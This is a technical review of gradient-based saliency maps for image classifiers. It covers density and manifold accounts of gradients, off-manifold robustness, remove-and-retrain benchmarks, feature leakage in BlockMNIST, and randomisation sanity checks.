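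∇ₓ log p(x | i) = ∇ₓ fᵢ(x)

because Z does not depend on the image. The left-hand side is the score of the class's distribution, meaning the direction in which an image becomes a more probable member of the class. If this implicit distribution resembles the real one, the logit gradient at a photograph of a bird points towards more typical birds and should show birdlike features. If it doesn't, the gradient may look like anything.

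This account also explains the shift. Adding g multiplies the density of every class by exp(g(x)). This changes how probable each image is overall but not the probability of each class given the image, which is all that training a classifier determines.

Under this theory, gradient ascent on a logit moves an image towards a peak of the implicit density, so the result may reveal little about what separates one class from another. A deletion test that records logits has a similar problem, because the change fᵢ(edited) − fᵢ(original) is the logarithm of a ratio of densities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommended recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

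### Raising and lowering the density match

Srinivas and Fleuret tested their account by training networks whose implicit densities matched the data better or worse. They used score matching, a method from 2005 that fits the slopes of a log-density instead of the density itself:

J = E[ ½‖∇log p_model(x) − ∇log p_data(x)‖² ]

The true slopes are unknown, but integration by parts removes them. Apart from a constant,

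J = E[ trace(∇² log p_model(x)) + ½‖∇log p_model(x)‖² ]

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. Minimising J makes the log-density level off and curve downwards at real images, so they sit near its local maxima.

Computing the trace exactly is too expensive for images, so Srinivas and Fleuret approximated it with random noise v:

trace ≈ (2/σ²) · E[ fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ]

Training now favours logits that fall when noise is added to an image. A small penalty on the square of the trace stops the method from putting an infinitely sharp spike at every training image. Anti-score-matching does the reverse, increasing the trace up to a threshold.

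They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The network used a smooth version of the ReLU, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. For comparison, they trained another network with a penalty on the size of the logit gradient. To judge the implicit densities, they generated images by gradient ascent and recorded how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class, a measure called GAN-test.

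| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient penalty both reduced the problem. The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They were much closer to the image after score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest after anti-score-matching.

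Srinivas and Fleuret also ran a pixel-removal test, in which they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's gradients did, even when the ordinary network classified the images. This also fits the idea that readable gradients reflect the images more than the particular classifier, which would weaken the case for using them as explanations.

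The experiment supports the density account but doesn't separate the effect of density from that of smoothness. Score matching includes a penalty on the gradient, and the gradient penalty alone gave the highest GAN-test score in the table with less loss of accuracy. Anti-score-matching worsens the density but also makes the logits curve more sharply. Smoothness could therefore explain much of the result. The outcome also depends on tuning. One setting reached 75.37% accuracy and a GAN-test score of 85.64%. Elsewhere in the same search, a tenfold increase in the stabilising penalty cut the GAN-test score from 73.39% to 40.72%.

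Srinivas and Fleuret left open why an ordinary network would match the data at all, and why a gradient penalty improves the match. They advised practitioners to avoid using logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

### Gradients and the image manifold

Random pixel values almost never produce a photograph, so researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold, in a space with many more dimensions. The tangent space at an image contains the small changes that stay on the sheet, such as making a handwritten digit slightly thicker or more slanted, while most other changes only add grain.

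Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that a map looks more structured and meaningful the more of it lies in the tangent space. For a map E they calculated

‖projection of E onto the tangent space‖ / ‖E‖

which is 1 if the map lies wholly in the tangent space and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

The tangent space can be computed exactly for images generated by a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on MNIST generated a new set of digits, each determined by 10 numbers. The derivatives of a digit's 1,024 pixels with respect to those numbers span its tangent space. A random map would have about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1 of its length in that space. The average fraction was 0.31 for the logit gradient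 of an ordinary network, 0.40 for gradient times input, and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network.

These figures help reconcile two descriptions of ordinary gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why they are so structured, whereas researchers who study robust networks usually call them noise. On these digits, an ordinary gradient is three times as aligned as a random map but less than half as aligned as a robust one. Even the robust gradient has more than half of its squared length outside the manifold's tangent space, since a fraction of 0.68 corresponds to only 46% of the squared length inside it.

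The ranking held on all six datasets, including chest X-rays and retina photographs. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input each had a larger fraction than the plain gradient. Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's fraction on the four datasets where it was tested.

Bordt and colleagues also ran a user study without telling participants what the pictures were. Participants compared the two parts of a digit map and chose the tangent part as more structured all 580 times. Between two maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times. On CIFAR-10, they judged 217 times that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient, and 36 times the reverse. The first result was almost guaranteed because any combination of tangent directions for a digit looks like pen strokes, so the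 other two are more informative.

Even a random map drawn from the tangent space looks structured, although it does not depend on the network. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Good classification does not guarantee that gradients align with the tangent space either. Bordt and colleagues proved this with an example in which the images lie along a curve. Half of the curve runs parallel to the first axis and half at right angles to it, and the sign of the first coordinate decides the class. The classifier with the widest margin makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first axis. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space for about half of the images and at right angles to it for the rest.

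The hypothesis is closely related to the density account. If images spread evenly through a thin band around the manifold, a network whose implicit density matches the real one has gradients in the tangent space. The link is weaker if density falls off with distance from the manifold, because the score at an image slightly off the manifold then points mostly back towards it, whatever the class. Bordt and colleagues suggested removing this effect by dividing the class density by the overall density of images, p(x). For C equally common classes, p(x | i)/p(x) equals C · p(i | x), so their correction gives the gradient of the log-probability, which is unaffected by a term common to all classes.

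### Why ordinary gradients leave the manifold

In one simple setting, gradients point off the manifold because training leaves part of the random initial weights unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied this setting in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assuming that all data lie in a flat subspace and that training changes only the first layer's weights. Each update to a unit's weights is then a combination of training images, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value.

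This part shows up in the gradient. If k of the network's m units are on and ℓ of the d input dimensions are at right angles to the data, then with high probability the off-manifold part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units on and 95% of the dimensions off the manifold, the bound is about 0.49, however many training images there are. The assumption only roughly fits small photographs. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 dimensions account for 90% of the variance, but the variance in the rest is not exactly zero.

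The theory also suggests two ways to shrink the leftover part of the weights. Training can start from smaller weights, or it can use weight decay, which multiplies the leftover part by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. In experiments with three-layer networks, smaller starting weights made attacks off the subspace harder but barely affected attacks within it. Leftover weights are probably not the whole explanation for deep networks, though. At a factor of 0.9999 per step, less than 1% of the leftover part would remain after 50,000 steps, yet networks trained with weight decay can also have noisy gradients.

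*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes an earlier argument that applies to networks of any depth. If a classifier's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold, the loss has almost no slope along the manifold, so any remaining gradient must point away from it. This argument concerns the loss gradient, but Bordt and colleagues saw something similar in logit gradients. At the start of training on their digits, the gradients were no better aligned with the manifold than random maps. Alignment rose quickly in the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline.

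*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks. Since these examples are made by following the loss gradient, the finding suggests that robust training keeps the gradient near the manifold.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues, whose 2023 paper distinguished the three meanings of alignment, connected the gradient's direction to the network's response to noise. Let u be a small random change to the image x and u_off the part of it at right angles to the tangent space. A function f, such as the output for one class, is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

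E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

A small ρ means that off-manifold noise causes only a small share of the total change. The gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f_on(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ

where ∇f_on is the gradient's projection onto the tangent space. The left-hand side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold.

These two conditions are equivalent for very small, normally distributed noise. The proof replaces f with its linear approximation, so that noise u changes the output by ∇f · u. For noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the average of (∇f · u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the off-manifold noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing one average by the other cancels σ², so the ratio in the first condition becomes the ratio in the second.

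For example, let the manifold be the horizontal axis of a plane and let f = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4), and 16/25, or 0.64, of its squared length lies off the manifold. The mean squared change in the output is 16σ² under vertical noise and 25σ² under noise in both directions, so the ratio is also 0.64.

The theorem is close to a restatement, since it describes one property of the gradient in two ways. It also holds only for small noise, because a larger off-manifold step might land on another part of a curved manifold. It does not explain why robust training should make a network insensitive to off-manifold changes in particular, when the usual penalties and attacks treat every direction alike.

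Srinivas and colleagues give two reasons to expect it. One is that a network can become more robust off the manifold without fitting the training images less well. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, and a gradient penalty pushes both towards zero. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the training loss worse, because the network needs some slope along the manifold to distinguish the classes. The off-manifold slope doesn't affect predictions on the training images, so the penalty can reduce it without raising that loss. In the example, a penalty could remove the 4 without changing any prediction on the horizontal axis, but removing the 3 would change those predictions.

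The other reason comes from linear models, where weight decay makes the weights a combination of the training images. If those images lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, and changing an image at right angles to the subspace doesn't affect the output.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analysed another solvable case, two classes with normally distributed measurements. Its theorem is that a robust classifier's gradient can be closer than an ordinary classifier's to the direction from one class to the other. For example, suppose the class centres differ by 1 in the first measurement and by 0.2 in the second, with variances of 1 and 0.01. An ordinary linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, so it gives the small but reliable second difference much more weight. Its weights, which are also its gradient, are (1, 20), 76 degrees away from the line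 between the centres. If robust training acts as though each variance were larger by 1, the weights are about (0.5, 0.2), only 10 degrees away.

None of this proves that robust training must make deep networks off-manifold robust. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their paper and rely on experiments instead.

### What the gradient of an optimal classifier shows

A Bayes optimal classifier is the best possible one, which knows exactly how probable each image is in each class. If all classes are equally common, its log-probability has the gradient

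∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

Every term on the right is the score of a class. If the image distribution itself defines the manifold, these scores follow it, and so does their weighted sum. The class probabilities are undefined off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of the distribution that extends to every point.

The gradient may lie on an even smaller set. Suppose each image consists of a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In photographs of cats and dogs taken in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Since the background has the same distribution in every class, it contributes the same amount d to every score. The probabilities sum to 1, so its contribution to the gradient is

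d − Σⱼ p(j | x) d = 0

What remains lies on the signal manifold, the directions in which only the informative part of the image changes. From this, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Feature leakage, where a gradient marks places that are informative only in other images, would be evidence that a network doesn't meet this condition.

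The result about the optimal classifier is a theorem, but the link to human perception remains a hypothesis. The signal is defined statistically, so in the earlier example of cows on grass, the grass counts as signal and even the optimal classifier's gradient should mark it. In a dataset with many varied classes, every background may carry some information about the class. There is then no useful division between signal and the rest of the image, and the gradient can legitimately highlight the whole image.

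Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. The letter was the same in every image, so it carried no information. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues made their main measurements on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. The training methods included gradient penalties, noisy images and adversarial attacks. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder that compresses the image to 128 numbers. They then added noise of a fixed length, either within that space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed.

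To measure perceptual alignment, they used a diffusion model to estimate the score. Its denoiser D turns a noisy image into a clean one, and

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

estimates the direction in which x becomes more probable. They compared this picture with the classifier's logit gradient using LPIPS, the similarity measure described earlier. On CIFAR-10 they repeated the training with ten random seeds. On full-sized ImageNet they used robust networks that others had trained and shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels to estimate its score.

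Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** With little or no robust training, networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Their gradients look unlike the score.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise falls steadily, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise hardly changes. The networks remain accurate, and their gradients are most similar to the score in this range.
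- **Excessive robustness.** Beyond some point, networks also stop responding to changes along the manifold, which they need in order to classify. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less similar to the score.

The pattern held across training methods on CIFAR-10, and it matches the argument that only on-manifold robustness reduces accuracy. The drop in similarity on small ImageNet images, mentioned earlier, fits the pattern too. On full-sized ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues saw only the rise because they had no excessively robust networks to test. The pattern also helps explain why Aggarwal and colleagues found readable gradients after very light adversarial training, and why stronger training eventually reduced accuracy.

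"Bayes-aligned" may be too strong a name for the middle regime. The comparison used on-manifold and off-manifold noise of equal length, but the estimated manifold has only 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, so off-manifold dimensions outnumber on-manifold ones by 23 to 1. When a network responds equally to both kinds of noise, about 96% of its gradient's squared length still lies off the manifold. The network must respond much more strongly to on-manifold noise before its gradient lies mostly in the tangent space. The tangent space is also an estimate whose accuracy depends on the autoencoder.

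*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines a network's whole perceptual manifold, roughly all the images that the network accepts as examples of a concept. For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, typical members of the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. These results fit the view that ordinary networks respond to far too many directions in pixel space, but the study doesn't test whether the gradient at a real photograph follows the manifold.

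The similarity measurements are also indirect, because nobody has the true optimal classifier for photographs. Srinivas and colleagues used the score of the image distribution as a proxy for that classifier's gradient. The score includes whatever makes the background look realistic, which the optimal gradient should leave out when the background is uninformative about the class. A close match is therefore better evidence that a gradient follows natural images in general than that it picks out the class.

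The theorem about optimal classifiers concerns probabilities, but the comparison used logits. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the total with the score for images of any class. Adding a common term g to every logit changes the sum of the logits without changing any probability. They found the same pattern using one class at a time, but a single logit also contains the common term.

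## Do the largest gradients mark the informative pixels?

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. This is difficult to test on photographs because nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network uses, so in addition to four image datasets and a theorem, they used artificial images in which they knew where the information was. The assumption often failed for ordinary networks and held reasonably well for adversarially trained ones.

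### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, accuracy may fall only because half-deleted photographs are unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Evidently, most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

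Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network for every test. It first uses the original network to make a map for each training and test image. It then replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour and trains the new network from scratch on the altered training images. The lower the new network's accuracy on the altered test images, the more information the map had located. Hooker and colleagues repeated each training run five times.

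They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 measurements, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless measurements first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as measurements were removed, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless measurements, 75% of the total, were gone.

On photographs, the plain gradient did worse than chance. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed:

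| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Strongest edges | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Largest gradients | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Largest in SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |

Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation also did no better than random removal in most cases. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, did far better than any of these.

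The plain gradient did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, so the 10% that survived were those with the most negative values, which may be large in size. When they kept only the 10% with the most positive gradients, ImageNet accuracy was 67.63%, again higher than with random pixels. Both ends of the ranking held more information than a random sample, which suggests that a gradient's size is more informative than its sign. When they squared the gradients, so that only size counted, the ranking became slightly better than random. Only the signed ranking did worse than random, but the improvement from squaring is too small to support the usual reading of a saliency map.

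### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

ROAR measures what is lost with the top-ranked pixels. The assumption is about order, so Shah and colleagues compared the two ends of the ranking directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy when only the top k% remain − accuracy when only the bottom k% remain

Both accuracies come from networks retrained on images that keep only the selected pixels, with all other values set to zero. If networks reached 60% accuracy with the top 20% of pixels and 65% with the bottom 20%, the score would be −5 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the logit gradient and averaged five runs for each setting.

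They trained plain networks with two hidden layers and no convolutions on SVHN and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

The results for ordinary training varied widely. On SVHN the score was positive at every fraction below 100%, as the assumption requires. On Fashion MNIST it was about the same as a random ranking's score at most fractions. For the two ResNets it was negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels remained, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network for predicting the class than the pixels with the smallest.

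Adversarial training made the scores positive on all four datasets. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network. Networks trained with a larger perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make during training, also scored higher, meaning they separated informative from uninformative pixels more sharply.

Not all ordinary convolutional networks have negative scores. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, but an Inception-v3 scored about 2 and a VGG-11 about 1. Adversarially trained versions of all three scored around 15. Their advantage is a more dependable finding than the negative scores, and it also held for loss gradients and for several retraining settings.

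### What retraining cannot settle

A retrained network may learn to use features that the original network ignored, especially once the features the original relied on have been removed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes both networks learn the same features. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but that evidence comes from intact images.

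Redundancy can also make the score useless for comparing rankings. Suppose every pixel in an image is positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single pixel then reveals the class, so every ranking of the pixels gets the same score, including one that perfectly describes what the network uses.

The shape of the removed area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a dataset of birds, choosing the pixels without reference to a network. A retrained network was 71.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered ones loses little information.

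A blurry map produces compact gaps in the image, which improve its ROAR score. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such biases. Among unblurred maps, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels removed.

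They also give an example in which a map with no information about the network gets the better score. Each image has two random black-or-white pixels, and its label is the colour of the first. One explanation method marks whichever pixel the network relies on. Some networks rely on the second, and when that pixel is removed, the label can still be read from the first. A fixed map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label.

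Song and colleagues did not test DiffROAR, but it uses the same kind of masks. Robust networks have smoother gradients, so their top-ranked pixels may form compact patches on the object and their bottom-ranked pixels may form patches of background, whereas scattered pixels would cover parts of both. This difference in shape could explain part of the robust networks' advantage. A high score shows that a map finds pixels informative about the label, but a good object detector could also do that without using the classifier.

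The values used to fill in missing pixels seem to matter less after retraining than in the deletion tests that *Back to the Baseline* examined. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they used random noise instead of zeros.

### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative, so that they didn't have to rely on retrained networks. Each BlockMNIST image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always holds the same square pattern crossed by diagonals. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, so its position doesn't help predict the class.

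Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. If large gradients marked the pixels that matter in each image, they should have fallen on the digit. Large gradients fell on both blocks in ordinary networks, and only on the digit in adversarially trained ones. The pattern was the same for a ResNet-18 and for a plain network without convolutions, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits together.

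Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks the null block because other images have a digit there. They called this feature leakage and tested it with BlockMNIST-Top, which changes only the layout, so that the digit is always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on these images had gradients that marked the digit and left the null block nearly blank. The null pattern had not changed, so its lines and corners cannot be why the gradient marked it before.

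Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top were only about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom, barely better than guessing. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, but it can still learn separate rules for top and bottom because it can use the image's edge to detect position, and the digits lie close to the edge.

Shah and colleagues also considered whether uninformative gradients are left over from the random starting weights, the mechanism that Melamed and colleagues later analysed in a simple setting. On the four ordinary datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with their starting values, so the problem seems to arise mostly during training.

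Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and one other method also marked the null block in ordinary networks. Occlusion uses no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes.

### Leakage in ten numbers

A much smaller example shows how leakage can arise in a network that classifies every input correctly. Each "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine are zero, so the last five positions never carry information about the class.

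Let s be the sum of the first five numbers. It always equals the class, so a network can classify perfectly by computing s. Up to a constant factor, the solution that Shah and colleagues derive is

f(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s)

which equals 2s as long as s lies between −1 and 1. Every one of the first five numbers enters s in the same way. For the image with +1 in third place, the gradient is therefore equally large at all five possible signal positions and zero at the five noise positions. It shows where signals occur in the dataset but not where the signal is in this image.

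The gradient is still correct, because a small increase in the fourth number would raise the score just as much as a small increase in the third. The mistake is to treat this sensitivity to change as a measure of how important each number's current value is. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the problem in this example, since only the third position remains. It may not help in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains white lines.

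The network's reliance on the sum also makes it easy to attack. If an attacker may change each number by 0.35, lowering all five takes s from 1 to −0.75 and flips the prediction. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads instead to a network like

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], summed over the first five positions

in which each unit watches one position and ignores values smaller than a third. The same attack lowers the third number to 0.65, which contributes 0.95, and each of the other four to −0.35, which contributes −0.05. The total is 0.75, so the prediction survives. On the unaltered image only the unit for +1 in third place is on, and the gradient is zero everywhere else.

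Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as these formulas suggest. Networks trained normally had equal gradients at all five signal positions, while those trained against changes of 0.35 had large gradients only at the position in use. The exact form of the robust solution is less certain. The conjecture covers attacks close to 0.5, but with five positions the network above fails at 0.4, and a threshold closer to 0.5 would do better.

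### The theorem and its limits

The theorem extends the ten-number case to images made of d blocks. The signal is a fixed pattern, added or subtracted according to the class, in one of the first d/2 blocks. Every block may also contain a little noise. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. For weights of a given total size, a max-margin classifier gets its least certain training example right by as much as possible.

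Chizat and Bach had earlier shown that if gradient descent on such an infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which links the leakage theorem to training. But the leakage theorem shows only that one max-margin classifier leaks. Others might not, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks of ordinary size.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, come closer to showing what training does. They study two-layer ReLU networks of finite width on two classes, each made up of several clusters, like different objects that share a label. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other. When only the first layer is trained, starting from small random weights, gradient descent gives each hidden unit weights that are roughly an average of its class's cluster centres, even though a more robust network exists with separate units for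 separate clusters.

Li and colleagues studied robustness, but their result also implies a form of leakage. If a unit's weights average several cluster centres, the gradient through that unit points towards all of them, whichever cluster the image belongs to. They also prove that labelling each cluster separately leads the network to learn the individual features and makes the resulting two-class classifier robust. Leakage may therefore depend partly on how coarse the labels are.

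How adversarial training prevents leakage is less clear. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on a simplified kind of data, ordinary training mainly learns features that an attacker can easily reverse, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. Off-manifold robustness is another possible explanation, since no BlockMNIST image has digits in both blocks. Neither proves that adversarial training removes leakage in the networks Shah and colleagues tested.

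Leakage also doesn't explain their most striking result, the negative DiffROAR scores. In the ten-number example, the five positions with the largest gradients include the signal in every image, so a network retrained on them can be 100% accurate. A network retrained on the other five has no signal to use and is 50% accurate, so the score is +50 points despite the leakage. Something else must make the pixels with the largest gradients less informative than those with the smallest in some ResNets, and the BlockMNIST experiments don't identify it.

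### Whether the network uses the null block

Later researchers have treated leakage as a fault in the network that better training could correct. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured it by applying Integrated Gradients to BlockMNIST and computing the length of the attributions in the null block, which would be zero if there were no leakage.

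| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% |
| One-step adversarial | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% |
| Multi-step adversarial | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% |
| Their own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% |

The attacks in the last column limit the total length of the change. The gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training both made the network clearly more robust but barely reduced leakage, so robustness alone is evidently not enough to prevent it. Even multi-step adversarial training, the kind Shah and colleagues used, removed only about 37% of the measured leakage, although the null block looked almost empty in their pictures.

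The two findings are compatible because the measure doesn't compare attributions in the null block with those on the digit. A network whose attributions are large everywhere scores badly even if the digit dominates its map, and shrinking all of them would improve its score without making it more selective.

A newer method gets most of this reduction without adversarial training. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edited the weights of a trained network so that an image with the null pattern produced the same internal signals as a cleaned copy. With one cleaned image, leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images reduced leakage to 2.929.

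Both papers describe leakage as reliance on the null block, but Shah and colleagues' evidence only partly supports this. The predicted class almost never changes when the null block is blacked out, so the network doesn't need it. Yet occlusion maps also mark the block, which means covering parts of it shifts the score, though not enough to change the predicted class. By contrast, the unused positions in the ten-number example are already zero, so covering them has no effect. Leakage in BlockMNIST may therefore reflect both a minor influence of the null pattern and sensitivity to a digit that could have been there.

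Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, define the informative pixels without reference to any network, as the smallest set that carries as much information about the class as the whole image, provided that the remaining pixels carry none. In BlockMNIST this set lies within the digit's block. They prove that methods based on erasing pixels can recover the set only if the network's output is stable when the uninformative pixels are erased, and they retrain networks to have this property. Gradients can mark uninformative pixels even when the prediction is stable. Ordinary BlockMNIST networks nearly always predict the same class after the null block is erased, yet their gradients still mark that block.

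## Randomisation and manipulation tests of gradient maps

Researchers can test a map without knowing which pixels are informative. They change the network or the image in a way that has a known effect on the predictions, then check whether the map changes as expected. For example, a map should change when the network loses everything it has learned. If the map changes while the predictions stay the same for every image, the predictions can't explain the change. Several popular methods fail at least one such test, although researchers disagree about what some of the failures mean.

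### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two now-standard tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. After each step, they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the map from the trained network. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time.

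The second test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Large networks can memorise wrong labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. On new images these networks did no better than chance. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

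They applied the first test to an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and both tests to smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They compared maps using three measures. Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, using either signed or absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. HOG similarity compares the directions of the edges visible in the maps.

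| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays marked |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

The result in the last row depends on the measure. A bird remained visible in the maps of one photograph after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the correlation without signs stayed high. But the correlation with signs dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. To find the reason, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers and found that the product still looked like the image. The effect is especially strong on MNIST, where the background is zero.

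Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own version, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. That layer decides between the classes, so the corrected result still counts against guided backpropagation.

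### Edges from an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two looked very similar, and guided backpropagation produced the closest match. Because objects have edges, an edge detector's output can seem to explain the prediction even though it depends only on the image.

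Architecture alone can produce edges too. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is a sum of filter weights, and only the units that are on contribute:

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ (weight linking the pixel to a unit) × (1 if that unit is on, 0 if it is off)

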